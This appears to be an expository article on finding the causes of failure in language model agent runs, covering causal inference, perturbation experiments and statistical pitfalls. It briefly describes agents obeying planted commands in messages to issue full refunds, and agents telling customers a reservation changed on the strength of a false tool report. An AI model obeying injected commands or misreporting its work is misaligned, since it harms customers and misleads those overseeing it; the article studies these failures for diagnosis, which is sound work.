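# Finding the causes of failure in language model agent runs

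## Agent runs, failures and what counts as a cause

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database, opening a document or sending an e-mail. The model sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Businesses use such agents to answer customers, keep stock records and change software. A task can take dozens or hundreds of steps, and when the agent fails, the log usually contains all of them. But the log does not show which steps caused the failure, and whoever maintains the agent needs to know that before deciding what to change.

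Researchers look for the causes of failure in several ways. Some deliberately change a run (a perturbation), for example by altering an instruction or breaking a tool, and observe what happens. Others compare many recorded runs, ask people or other models to identify the step that caused the failure, or restart a failed run partway through with something changed. These methods produce different kinds of evidence, which are easy to confuse. Distinguishing them requires a fairly exact definition of cause, which statisticians and computer scientists developed long before language model agents existed.

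### How a run unfolds

Step t of a run begins with a history h_t, which contains the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the task, and everything the agent has done and received so far. The model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of this text, and the software draws one of them as the action a_t, typically a tool call. The tool returns an observation o_t, the software adds the action and the observation to the history, and the next step starts from the longer text. The whole sequence, from task to outcome, is called the run or trajectory. At the end, a checker inspects the final state of the environment and sets the outcome Y to 1 for success or 0 for failure.

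In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office of an online retailer on this pattern. Their agents read tickets and policies, look up orders, issue refunds and adjust stock. The checker then compares the result with what the task required, and refunds must match to the cent. The failed runs they selected for study averaged 66 steps, and the longest had 152.

The same agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. One reason is random sampling, since a different draw at one step changes the history that the next step builds on. Developers can set the "temperature", which controls how random the draw is, to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely continuation. Even then, as Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay*, the output of models served over the internet varies. The hardware rounds its sums, the order of adding affects the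 rounding, and the order can change with the number of requests that the provider processes together. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the software picks.

An agent's results can vary widely between attempts at the same task. Agents in the simulated back office failed cleanly on 124 first attempts. Canale and Soulis had them try each of those tasks twice more and counted a failure as systematic if the agent failed at least two of its three attempts. Only 78 qualified, and they kept the 62 most stable. When they restored the agent to a randomly chosen step, had it repeat its original action and let it continue, it still succeeded in 27.7 percent of continuations. A single failure is therefore one draw from a distribution of outcomes, and a cause of failure is generally something that shifts that distribution.

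### A refund that goes wrong

Canale and Soulis illustrate a point about repair with an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Suppose a customer complains that a €200 order arrived late. The retailer's documents include an outdated policy, which grants a 15 percent refund for late orders, and the current one, which grants 10 percent. The agent has opened the outdated policy, and at step 5 it looks up the customer's orders when it should have opened the current policy. It spends the next 34 steps correctly checking dates and earlier refunds. At step 40 it refunds €30 instead of €20. It then confirms the amount by e-mail and closes the ticket, and the checker sets Y to 0.

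The error enters this run at step 5, but the retailer's records are first wrong at step 40. Opening the current policy at step 5, 12 or 39 would probably rescue the run, and so would entering €20 at step 40. After step 40 it is too late, since the agent has no tool for taking money back. Which step was to blame therefore depends on whether the question is about where the error began, where it appeared or where it could have been fixed. Canale and Soulis accept a repair at step 5 or step 40 as equally valid, and remark that labelling one step as the root cause would exclude the other.

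Shah makes a similar distinction using a support agent that receives a message containing a planted command to refund the customer in full. The agent finds the customer's order, decides to pay the refund, calls the refund tool and sends a courteous reply. Shah considers it a category error to blame the refund call, because that call only carried out a decision made one step earlier. That seems right for the planted command, but it fits the late parcel less well, because step 40 is also the agent's last chance to check the rate, and checking would have caught the mistake.

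### Causes as interventions

Most of this research takes its notion of cause from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2009), in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, works with structural causal models. Such a model has one equation for each variable, which determines the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything left out. An agent run takes this form without much forcing:

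- a_t = f(h_t, u_t), where f is the language model with its sampling software and u_t the luck of the draw;
- o_t = g(a_1, …, a_t, w_t), where g is the environment and w_t whatever is unpredictable in it;
- Y = C(final state), where C is the checker.

Because the history contains all earlier actions and observations, every step has an arrow to each later step and none to earlier ones. Shah draws multi-step runs this way. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) does the same for a shorter exchange with four variables: the user's prompt, the agent's action, the environment's feedback and the agent's final report.

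An intervention in Pearl's sense, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for the variable X with the constant x and leaves all the other equations unchanged. In the refund run, do(a_5 = open the current policy) sets the action at step 5 instead of letting the model choose it. The tool returns the text of the policy, and from step 6 the model chooses as before, but from a different history. P(Y = 1 | do(a_5 = open)) is the success rate we would get if we imposed this step on every run, whereas P(Y = 1 | a_5 = open) is the success rate among runs in which the agent chose to open the policy itself.

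The two can differ because of a confounder, something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose some tickets are hard because they involve many orders and long documents. On these tickets, the agent is more likely to skip the policy and more likely to make an arithmetic mistake. Invented counts for 200 recorded runs illustrate the effect.

| Tickets | Agent read the policy | Agent skipped the policy |
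|---|---|---|
| Easy (100 runs) | 72 of 80 succeeded | 10 of 20 succeeded |
| Hard (100 runs) | 10 of 20 succeeded | 8 of 80 succeeded |
| All (200 runs) | 82 of 100 succeeded | 18 of 100 succeeded |

An agent that skips the policy can still succeed, since the old and new rules give the same amount on some orders. Across all runs, the success rate is 64 percentage points lower when the agent skips the policy. Within each difficulty level the gap is 40 points, from 90 to 50 percent on easy tickets and from 50 to 10 percent on hard ones. The other 24 points arise because the runs that skipped the policy were mostly on hard tickets. If difficulty is the only confounder, averaging over it gives the effect of skipping, P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, C) P(C), where Y is success, X is whether the agent reads or skips the policy, and C is difficulty. The resulting success rates are 70 percent for runs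 made to read the policy and 30 percent for runs made to skip it.

Pearl shows that adjusting for the direct causes of X is always enough, provided that no unmeasured factor links the variables in some other way. For an agent, the direct cause of a_5 is the history h_5, which is in the log word for word. Adjusting for the full history is rarely practical, though, because two runs seldom share an identical history beyond the first few steps. With no matching run to compare, the analyst usually adjusts for rough descriptions such as "hard ticket" instead, which may leave much of the confounding in place.

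Randomisation avoids the difficulty. The experimenter tosses a coin at step 5 and makes the agent read or skip according to the result. The statistician Donald Rubin explains in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008) that random assignment balances the two groups in expectation on every characteristic fixed beforehand, including those that nobody has measured. In Rubin's framework, each unit, here a run that has reached step 5, has two potential outcomes: Y(1) if it receives the treatment and Y(0) if it does not. The effect on that unit is the comparison of the two, only one of which can be observed.

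The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), and added that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative. "Skipping the policy caused the failure" is therefore incomplete until we say what the agent would have done instead. It could have opened the current policy at step 5 or at step 6, and compared with opening it at step 6, skipping it at step 5 may have had no effect. Rubin goes further and claims "No causation without manipulation", which Pearl rejects as too narrow. This disagreement seldom matters for agents, because an experimenter can set almost any action or observation. It does matter for explanations such as "the agent was overconfident", because nobody can manipulate overconfidence without first defining what would count as changing it.

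### Mediators, total and direct effects

A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. In the refund run, the amount entered at step 40 is a mediator because skipping the policy leads to the wrong amount, which leads to failure. In recorded runs, a mediator can look the same as a confounder, since both are correlated with the supposed cause and the outcome. Pearl uses this to argue that no statistical test can define confounding. Someone has to know or assume which variables influence which. In agent runs, the order of the steps rules out some possibilities, since step 40 cannot have influenced step 5.

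The total effect of skipping the policy compares do(skip) with do(read) and lets everything downstream follow. An experimenter who changes step 5 and reruns the agent from there measures a total effect, because the agent then chooses all the later steps afresh. A direct effect is the part that does not pass through a given mediator. To make the example yield one, suppose for a moment that the current policy also requires an e-mail with a reference number. Skipping it now does harm along two paths, through the amount and through the missing reference. The controlled direct effect fixes the amount by intervention and varies only step 5:

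E[Y | do(skip), do(amount = €20)] − E[Y | do(read), do(amount = €20)].

The size of this direct effect depends on the value at which the mediator is fixed. If the amount is fixed at €20, the missing reference determines whether the run passes, and the direct effect is large. If the amount is fixed at €30, the run fails whatever the e-mail contains, and the direct effect is zero. Pearl therefore also defines a natural direct effect and a natural indirect effect. The natural direct effect holds the amount at the value it would have taken in the same run had the agent read the policy. The natural indirect effect leaves step 5 unchanged and sets the amount to what skipping would have produced. Both effects refer to two versions of the same run at once, and even an ideal experiment cannot in general measure them without further assumptions.

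Pearl warns against a shortcut for estimating the direct effect, which is to take only the recorded runs in which the amount came out right and compare those that read the policy with those that skipped it. An agent that skipped the policy and still refunded the right amount probably had an unusually easy ticket, so selecting on the amount makes the groups differ in ticket difficulty too. A later section returns to experiments that set a mediator rather than select on it.

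### Three levels of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into levels and says that no amount of information from a lower level can answer a question from a higher one.

The lowest level is association, P(y | x), which here is how often runs that skip the policy fail. This rate can be calculated directly from logs, and in the invented counts it is 82 percent. The next level is intervention, P(y | do(x)), which is how often the agent would fail if it were made to skip the policy. Here the rate is 70 percent, and finding it requires either an experiment or recorded runs together with an assumption about confounders.

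The top level is the counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened. For a run in which the agent skipped the policy and failed, the question is whether the agent would have succeeded if it had read the policy. Pearl argues that experiments cannot answer this kind of question because nobody can take patients who have had a drug and observe how they would have fared without it.

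Software can restore an agent's run to step 5 exactly and try the other action, but this only partly escapes the limit of seeing just one potential outcome. Holland gives the example of a light switch. After flicking it, we would normally claim to know both potential outcomes, but not if the light had already been going on and off by itself. Agent runs also vary by chance. If the restored run reads the policy and succeeds, it might also have succeeded on a second try without reading it. Repeated continuations give a success rate for each action from that state, which is unusually specific knowledge about the effect of an intervention, but they do not recover the chance events of the original run.

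### Three questions about failure

Holland notes that some writers on causation want to measure the effects of a cause, some want to find the causes of a given effect, and others want to understand causal mechanisms. Researchers who study failing agents have the same three aims, often within one paper.

The first question is whether some disturbance harms the agent. Suppose an experimenter hides the current policy in a randomly chosen half of the runs, and the agent succeeds in 50 percent of the undisturbed runs and 30 percent of the others. The answer is that difference of 20 points, with a margin of error, for this agent on these tickets. It shows that the agent makes some use of the policy when it can find it, but not why the agent fails when nothing is hidden. Hiding the policy would also hurt an agent that always opens the current policy and fails only through bad arithmetic, quite possibly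 more, even though none of that agent's ordinary failures came from a missing policy.

The second question concerns one failure that has already happened. An answer names an event in the run and an alternative to it, and gives the probability that the run would have succeeded under that alternative. John Stuart Mill thought such questions much harder than questions about effects, and *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) repeats his warning for modern statisticians. The refund example illustrates the difficulty. Of 100 runs made to skip the policy, 70 fail, while 70 of 100 succeed when made to read it. If reading never turns a success into a failure, the 30 runs that succeed without the policy would also succeed with it, so reading would have prevented 40 of the 70 failures, or 57 percent. But reading might occasionally do harm, by lengthening the history or through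 a misread clause. If the 30 runs that succeed without the policy are exactly the 30 that fail with it, reading would have prevented all 70 failures. Both cases produce the same two success rates, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

Pearl calls this quantity the probability of necessity and gives general formulas for its bounds. Knowing more about the particular run narrows the bounds. If the ticket was a hard one, for example, the same reasoning puts the probability between 44 and 56 percent. Restoring the exact state at step 5 gives us more of this information than a doctor could ever have about a patient.

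Researchers disagree about whether the remaining gap can be closed. Pearl would use the structural equations to compute the answer. The statistician Philip Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, agrees that questions about the causes of an effect seem to need some counterfactual logic. But he objects to using the same mathematics for them as for questions about the effects of causes, and thinks people underrate how hard they are to model. Pearl's case is stronger for agents than for medicine, because an agent's equations exist as code. Shah found that a model running locally, one request at a time and with a fixed random seed, replays exactly, so the same noise can be reused. Once step 5 changes, however, the model is given a different history and assigns different probabilities, so the same random number may select an unrelated action. Which action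 it selects depends on how the sampler is programmed. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* relies on a sampling scheme that keeps the alternative text close to the original when the prompt changes only slightly. That choice is reasonable, but the answer to what would have happened in this very run depends on it.

The third question is what mechanism usually produces such failures. A failure mechanism is a chain of events that recurs across runs and through which some condition lowers the chance of success. For the refund agent, the mechanism might be that when the outdated policy is first in the list of documents, the agent opens it and looks no further, applies the old rate, and refunds the wrong amount. The answer would also state what share of the agent's failures on late-delivery tickets this mechanism accounts for. Each link in the chain is a claim about what an intervention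 would do. Reordering the documents should change how often the agent reads the current policy, making it read that policy should change the amount, and correcting the amount should change the outcome.

The stated share is a different sort of claim, about how often the chain operates when nobody interferes. Neither testing the links one by one nor explaining a single run can establish it. The agent in the example may have skipped the policy because of chance in sampling, and might not do so again in a hundred attempts. If so, step 5 caused this failure but has little to do with the others.

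## Experiments that inject perturbations and measure instability

An experimenter can test whether a disturbance harms an agent by causing the disturbance and counting the failures. Engineers have long tested hardware and software this way, and call it fault injection. In experiments on language model agents, the fault may be a false tool result, a vague request or an outdated instruction. Disturbed agents do worse in nearly all such experiments, and in some, tiny disturbances make runs diverge. These results show that a disturbance can do harm, but it takes several more steps to establish what causes ordinary failures.

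### Editing what the agent receives

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) edits the material that an agent works from. Each edit targets the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the tool contract (the names, arguments and descriptions of the available tools). It removes information that the agent needs, adds irrelevant information or makes something incorrect, which gives 12 families of perturbation. In a programming task, for instance, removing information from the context could mean deleting the error message that the agent needs to diagnose the problem. An edit that adds irrelevant information to the procedures could put an obsolete review process beside the current one. An edit that makes the tool contract incorrect could list a tool as "search-code" when its name on the server is "search_code".

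One language model wrote the edits from examples, and an independent one checked that each edit changed only its declared target, preserved the goal and the correct answer, left at least one route to success, and produced a task that ran. Xu and colleagues rejected and regenerated any edit that failed a check. When an edit removed something essential, a simulated user would supply it if the agent asked.

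Ten models from seven companies attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents and Toolathlon. APEX-Agents covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, while Toolathlon covers long tasks across ordinary software applications. Each model ran every task once unchanged and once in each of the 12 perturbed versions. With the perturbations, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8 percent, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4 percent. All ten models scored lower on both benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, the relative losses ranged from 2.5 percent for Kimi-K3 to 46.6 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

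The most harmful edits differed between the benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, the most damaging target was the procedures, and the most damaging type of edit was redundant information. On Toolathlon, missing information in the user's request did far more harm than the other 11 combinations of target and type. These comparisons use the five models with scores for every family on both benchmarks.

The perturbations hardly changed the length of a typical run. Xu and colleagues divided each perturbed run's tool calls, turns and tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) by those of the matching clean run. The median ratio was between 0.82 and 1.11 for every type and target of perturbation. But a few runs got stuck in loops and became long enough to raise the mean ratio of input tokens close to two for incorrect edits and for edits to the context.

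The scores do not show what went wrong inside the runs, so Xu and colleagues read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded on the clean task and failed on a perturbed version. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value or an answer might be wrong. In two it expressed a passing doubt, and in one it stated a problem and gave up. The agent never suspected that its instructions, context or tools had been altered. The most common first error, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in the answer.

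They also trace individual failures step by step. One task asked how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The answer is the difference between two valuation multiples, times the target's yearly earnings: (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or 5,871.6 million dollars. The edit deleted the 17.1 from a plan sketched in the earlier conversation, although the figure still appeared twice in the slides available to the agent. The agent didn't reread the slides or ask the user for the missing figure. It reported only the price the buyer pays, 4.5 × 466, or 2,097.0 million dollars.

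### Measuring how far runs diverge

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) measured divergence directly in committees of five language model agents that debated a policy question for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent read the scenario, a table of the committee's current positions and the latest 15 arguments, then wrote an argument and divided its preference among three options. The experiment covered 12 scenarios on subjects such as health, immigration and climate.

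The average of the five agents' preferences gives the committee's position in round t of run i, written p_t^(i). The distance between R runs is the average over all pairs of runs:

D(t) = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} ‖p_t^(i) − p_t^(j)‖.

For example, two committees at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) are √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14 apart. The largest possible distance is √2, when each committee puts all its weight on a different option. Shimao and colleagues then fit a straight line to log D(t) over rounds 3 to 20. A positive slope means that the distance grows by a roughly constant factor per round. With natural logarithms, a slope of 0.05 means growth of about 5 percent per round, or a factor of 2.3 from round 3 to round 20. The idea comes from chaos theory, but they don't claim that the committees are chaotic in the mathematical sense.

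In their cleanest test, Shimao and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a single GPU with settings that removed all randomness, and exact reruns of a committee of agents were identical. They then gave the committee 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rephrasings and nine formatting changes, all checked by hand to confirm that the facts and options stayed the same. The runs diverged in nearly all of the 12 scenarios, and the final recommendation often changed. They define fragility as one minus the share of versions that produce the most common recommendation, so a fragility of 0.60 means that this recommendation appears in only 8 of the 20 versions. Fragility was often lower when the agents voted once without debating, so debate seems to amplify differences created by the wording.

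The slope measures how fast a distance grows and gives little information about its size. A distance that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 has a steep slope but may never matter. Small distances can still matter, since committees at (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) are only 0.014 apart but favour different options. Fragility is closer than the slope to what a user of such a committee would care about.

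A second set of committees used commercial models served over the internet, whose outputs vary even at temperature zero. Shimao and colleagues repeated the same prompt about 20 times and measured how far the reruns drifted apart. In one health scenario, the slope was 0.022 for five copies of one model without assigned roles, 0.054 with roles, and 0.095 for a mixture of models without roles. At these slopes, the distance grows by factors of about 1.5, 2.5 and 5 from round 3 to round 20. Combining roles with mixed models gave a slope of 0.052, so adding variety did not always increase divergence.

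They used these committees to test one explanation of the growth, that agents keep reacting to their own earlier arguments. When they cut the number of past arguments each agent could see from 15 to 3, the slope fell in all four scenarios tried. Cutting it to one also lowered the slope in both scenarios where they tried that. Five agents produce five arguments a round, so 15 arguments cover three rounds and 3 cover less than one. This is the study's closest test of a mechanism, because it changes a suspected cause and measures the effect. But they ran it only on the committees that already varied between reruns, so it doesn't show whether a shorter memory would also limit the effect of a small rewording in the deterministic committees.

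### Faulty tools, noisy users and damaged weights

Other experiments disturb tools, users or the model itself, and some add further measures of instability. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) ran agents through 1,280 attempts at tasks such as booking flights and handling returns. Success fell from 96.9 to 88.1 percent when the requests were reworded and came with distractions and corrections. The paper also reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, with k = 2. An agent with a 50 percent chance of success in each attempt at every task has a pass^2 of 25 percent, while an agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails the rest has the same average success but a pass^2 of 50 percent. The difference between average success and pass^2 therefore measures how much outcomes vary between attempts at the same task.

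*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) tested 24 model configurations with noisy users and noisy tools, four times per task, and found that accuracy fell by an average of 20.8 percent. It measures instability by entropy, which is high at a step when the model spreads its probability over many continuations. Entropy was highest at the start of a run when users were noisy, and stayed high from the middle onward when tools were. However, entropy measures the model's uncertainty at a step, so it can be high even when two runs end up doing the same thing.

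In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran 400 tasks undisturbed and under four kinds of tool fault. A fault either produced an error message or silently returned a plausible wrong value, and it either disappeared after one call or persisted. The agents' recovery rate was on average 37 percentage points lower for silent faults than for faults with an error message, even after a warning that tools might fail. For faults that disappeared after one call, agents recovered 81 percent of the time with an error message and 28 percent without.

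Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, damaged the model instead, by flipping two random bits in one of its weights before a run. For each of 218 tasks, they made 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 damaged runs. This unusually large number of runs per task helps in judging how much of a difference is due to chance.

### What an injection establishes

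Let p_i(0) be the agent's probability of success on task i without the perturbation and p_i(1) its probability with it. Running both versions of n tasks estimates

Δ = (1/n) × Σ [p_i(1) − p_i(0)],

the average effect of that perturbation on that agent over those tasks. Each task serves as its own control, so difficulty cannot act as a confounder. If both runs start from the same state, only the edit and chance distinguish them. The result is therefore a causal effect, which is what Xu and colleagues gain from their matched pairs. Assigning the perturbation at random to different tasks would also give one, with more noise. No comparison of recorded runs gives one so cheaply.

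An average effect near zero can include serious individual faults. Random damage to the weights of Qwen3.6-27B barely changed its average susceptibility to planted commands, which was 32.7 percent without damage and 32.5 percent with it. Rubey and colleagues then took one damaged copy that had obeyed a planted command and ran it on all the benchmark's tasks. Its susceptibility was 43 percent, compared with 31 percent for the intact model. In tasks involving the messaging service Slack, it was 92 percent, compared with 57 percent. Because they picked this copy for having failed once, the result doesn't show how common such damage is.

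An average effect may be enough to choose between two agents or decide whether to add a retry rule, but it is not enough to explain ordinary failures.

### Faults that seldom occur

Injection experiments measure how much a fault raises the failure rate, but the share of failures it explains also depends on how often it occurs in ordinary runs. Suppose an agent fails in 30 percent of runs without a certain fault and 60 percent of runs with it. An experiment that injects the fault into half of the runs will make it look like a leading cause of failure. If it occurs in only 2 percent of ordinary runs, however, the overall failure rate is 0.98 × 30 + 0.02 × 60 = 30.6 percent, so the fault explains 0.6 of the 30.6 points, or about 2 percent of failures. A milder fault that raises the failure rate from 30 to 40 percent but occurs in half of all runs explains 5 of 35 points, or 14 percent, yet injection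 alone would rank it below the first fault.

In general, if a fault occurs in a share f of runs and raises the failure rate from q₀ to q₁, it explains

f(q₁ − q₀) / [q₀ + f(q₁ − q₀)]

of all failures, provided that it strikes easy and hard tasks alike. Injection supplies q₀ and q₁. The frequency f has to come from records of ordinary use, and experimenters generally choose it themselves. In the setting that Gupta used for most of the fault tests, 17.5 percent of tool calls go wrong. If faults strike independently, a task with five calls then meets at least one in about 62 percent of runs.

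Wang and colleagues chose their categories of noise more realistically, taking ones that were both common and damaging from logs of real interactions. They then tuned the instructions for generating the noise to do as much damage as possible to a reference agent while keeping the tasks solvable. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but it means that the 20.8 percent loss was measured under noise selected to be harmful. Everyday noise of the same categories would presumably do less damage.

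### What the edit changed, and how it did harm

An edit usually changes several things at once. To make a request redundant, Xu and colleagues allowed the generating model to put at least 300 words of plausible backstory in front of it. This adds irrelevant facts, but it also lengthens the text, pushes the request further down and alters the tone. If the agent then fails, any of these changes may be responsible. APEX-Agents contains no earlier conversations, so to edit the context there, the generating model had to invent a conversation and then corrupt it. Unless the clean run includes the intact version of that conversation, the comparison also measures the effect of adding one.

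The verifier only partly solves this problem. It rules out edits that touch two targets, change the correct answer or make the task impossible. Without it, a failure might not be evidence about the agent. But it does not hold length or style constant within the target. The committee study does somewhat better. In one scenario, Shimao and colleagues found that formatting changes alone made the runs diverge, so vocabulary cannot explain the divergence there. Their memory test is harder to interpret, since hiding 12 of the 15 arguments also shortens the prompt and removes dissenting views. Separating such explanations requires more versions of the edit, for example a neutral passage of the same length.

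Even a perfectly clean edit measures only the total effect of a change, not the path by which it affected the outcome. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. In one of its tests, an airline agent tries to change a reservation. The tool reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged, which the agent can discover by looking it up again. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report, usually by telling the customer that the change had gone through.

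In only 17 of the 101 runs, the agent had seen contrary evidence before it relied on the tool's false report. In 57 runs it never saw any, and in 27 it saw the unchanged reservation only after relying on the report. Two of the five models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra, relied on the report in every run, so their scores are identical, but they need different repairs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the unchanged reservation and needs to be made to check for it, while GPT-5.6-Terra usually looked it up too late and needs to be made to check sooner.

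Reading the runs, as Xu and colleagues did for 30 failures, can show part of how an error spread, such as a corrupted value passing from a document into the answer. It cannot show that the agent would have succeeded with the correct value, because the agent might have made another mistake anyway.

### Diverging runs that succeed

Instability and failure are separate properties, so an experiment has to test whether one leads to the other. Two runs of the refund agent may look up the orders in a different sequence and word their e-mails differently, yet refund the same correct amount. A measure that compares steps will register divergence, although nothing has gone wrong. An agent that always opens the outdated policy and refunds €30 instead of €20 is stable but fails every time.

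The committee study can't show how instability relates to accuracy, because its policy scenarios have no correct answer. Shimao and colleagues name that relationship as a next step. A committee that changes its recommendation when the formatting changes is clearly unreliable, but this is a different fault from getting the answer wrong.

On tasks with a correct answer, models often still succeed when a perturbation disrupts their behavior. On a set of smart-home commands, Rubey and colleagues found that damaging a model's weights increased the amount of text it wrote by 51 percent but lowered accuracy only from 75.6 to 71.4 percent. On a multi-turn benchmark, damaged copies of Qwen3.6-27B still completed the task in 24 percent of the runs that contained a malformed tool call. The agent detected that nothing had changed, or compared its call with the tool's specification, and tried again. Xu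 and colleagues found that perturbing Hunyuan-3-High raised the mean number of tokens in its successful runs by 73 percent but left the median almost unchanged, so some of the very long runs must have succeeded.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their entropy analysis captures only correlations between noise and instability. They also propose a strict criterion under which a run succeeds only if the final result is correct and every step is valid. A run that takes an invalid step but recovers counts as a failure. This may suit a bank that wants to audit each step, but it builds the link between instability and failure into the definition of failure. Testing that link requires scoring the outcome separately from the steps.

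### Edits fitted to the task

An edit has to suit its task, since a procedure can be corrupted only in a task that has one. The choice of edit may therefore depend on properties of the task that also affect how much harm an edit does. Suppose every kind of edit lowers scores by 30 points on long tasks and 10 points on short ones. If edits to procedures are made mostly on long tasks and edits to tools mostly on short ones, edits to procedures will look up to three times as harmful. Matching each perturbed run with a clean run of the same task doesn't remove this bias, even though it makes each comparison of clean with perturbed fair.

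Applying every kind of edit to every task largely prevents differences between tasks from distorting comparisons between edits. Zhu and colleagues put each of their 400 tasks through all four faults, so they compare silent and visible faults on the same tasks. Xu and colleagues describe a step in which a model selects a suitable target and type of edit for a task, but in the main experiment every task received all 12 families of edits. The model generating the edits still decided exactly what to change within each family. For Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered the score by 21 points, and removing a tool lowered it by 5. These two edits were made on partly different tasks, so Xu and colleagues call the comparison descriptive.

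The reported tasks may also be unrepresentative. Xu and colleagues report results for the 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks on which all clean and perturbed runs finished within their computing budget. If these tasks are shorter or simpler than the other 54, the average effect of the perturbations on those 54 could be larger or smaller.

### Differences that arise by chance

Suppose an agent succeeds in 70 percent of its runs and a perturbation has no effect on it. If an experimenter runs each task once clean and once perturbed, the clean run will succeed and the perturbed run will fail in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 percent of the pairs. The reverse will happen in another 21 percent. An experimenter who collects only the first kind of pair will have 21 examples from every 100 pairs in which the perturbation appears to have broken the agent, each with a log containing some step that looks like the cause. The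 experimenter has to count the reverse pairs too to see that the perturbation had no effect.

Selecting tasks by their clean result causes a similar error. If an experimenter perturbs only the tasks that an agent has just solved, the clean success rate is 100 percent by construction. With the same agent and the same ineffective perturbation, the perturbed rate is 70 percent, so the perturbation appears to lower success by 30 points. He and colleagues used such a filter, but it affects their results less because they count how often agents rely on a false statement, not how much success falls.

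Xu and colleagues made one run per version of a task, at the providers' default temperature, so each model's score on a benchmark rests on 25 clean and 300 perturbed runs. The perturbed scores are fairly precise, but with only 25 runs, the standard error of a clean score (the typical size of a chance deviation) can reach 10 points.

The ten models together have 250 clean runs per benchmark, and the standard error of the average loss is at most about 3 points. The average loss was 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and 6.6 on Toolathlon, and all ten models lost points on both, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result. Chance could often explain a single model's loss, however. GPT-5.6-Sol lost 4.9 points on APEX-Agents and Kimi-K3 lost 1.0, and no model lost more than 9 points on Toolathlon. Xu and colleagues infer that robustness depends on the environment because the models rank almost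 independently on the two benchmarks, but rankings that were mostly noise would show the same pattern.

The 30 audited failures are more exposed to chance, because each is a single pair of clean and perturbed runs. The published figures allow a rough check for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Toolathlon. Its clean score of 28 percent is 7 tasks out of 25, and those 7 tasks had 84 perturbed versions. The audit covers 20 failures among these, which leaves 64 successes. The perturbed score of 21.4 percent is also about 64 successes in 300 runs, so the model hardly ever succeeded on a perturbed task after failing the clean one. If chance alone were responsible, such pairs should be as common, on average, as pairs in which the model passed the clean task and failed the perturbed one.

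This evidence of an effect depends on just seven clean successes. Suppose the perturbations did nothing and the model always had a 76 percent chance (64 in 84) of success on these seven tasks and no chance on the others. All seven clean runs would then succeed about 15 percent of the time, so the result does not establish that perturbation caused each of the 20 failures. The audit also captures little of the decline on APEX-Agents. The model's score there fell by 41 points, equivalent to 123 complete successes over 300 runs, but only ten of the audited failures come from that benchmark. Most of the decline presumably comes from partly correct work that the audit did not count as failure.

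Finer comparisons between faults are less reliable because they rest on differences of only a few runs. The finding that rewriting a tool's description does more harm than removing the tool rests on a net loss of 4 successes in 19 pairs versus 1 in 19. Gupta reports that limits on how often an agent may call a tool do the most damage, and that mixed faults partly cancel out, but with 80 attempts per condition, the success rates of 93.75 and 96.25 percent are 75 and 77 successes. The obvious remedy is to repeat runs both with and without the fault, as Rubey and colleagues did, though even they ask for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation.

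Shimao and colleagues use deterministic committees, so an exact rerun changes nothing and any difference between two versions of a scenario must come from the wording. Such a difference shows that this committee would have decided differently on this occasion had the text been formatted another way, which an average effect would not show. But if almost any harmless change can alter the decision, the effect of a particular change is uninformative. Suppose a deterministic agent succeeds with the original request and fails once someone adds a misleading sentence. The misleading content may have caused the failure, or a harmless sentence of the same length might have had the same effect. To find out, the experimenter has to try many wordings of both the misleading and the harmless sentence and compare the agent's success rates with each.

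## Statistical comparisons of recorded runs

Anyone who operates an agent soon has thousands of logs, and comparing the successful runs with the failed ones takes almost no effort. Unlike an injection experiment, this comparison covers failures that occurred on their own. But successful and failed runs differ in many ways at once, as with the easy and hard refund tickets, and research on the length of runs shows that this can make the comparison badly misleading.

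### Run length and failure

Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that the failed runs of two software-repair agents were 12.6 to 82.5 percent longer than their successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an agent succeeded on 279 of the 287 tasks it ended within 20 actions, but on only 24 of the 170 that took it 61 to 100 actions. The same paper cautions that length reflects the difficulty of the task as well as the agent's behavior, so these figures alone do not show that long runs cause agents to fail.

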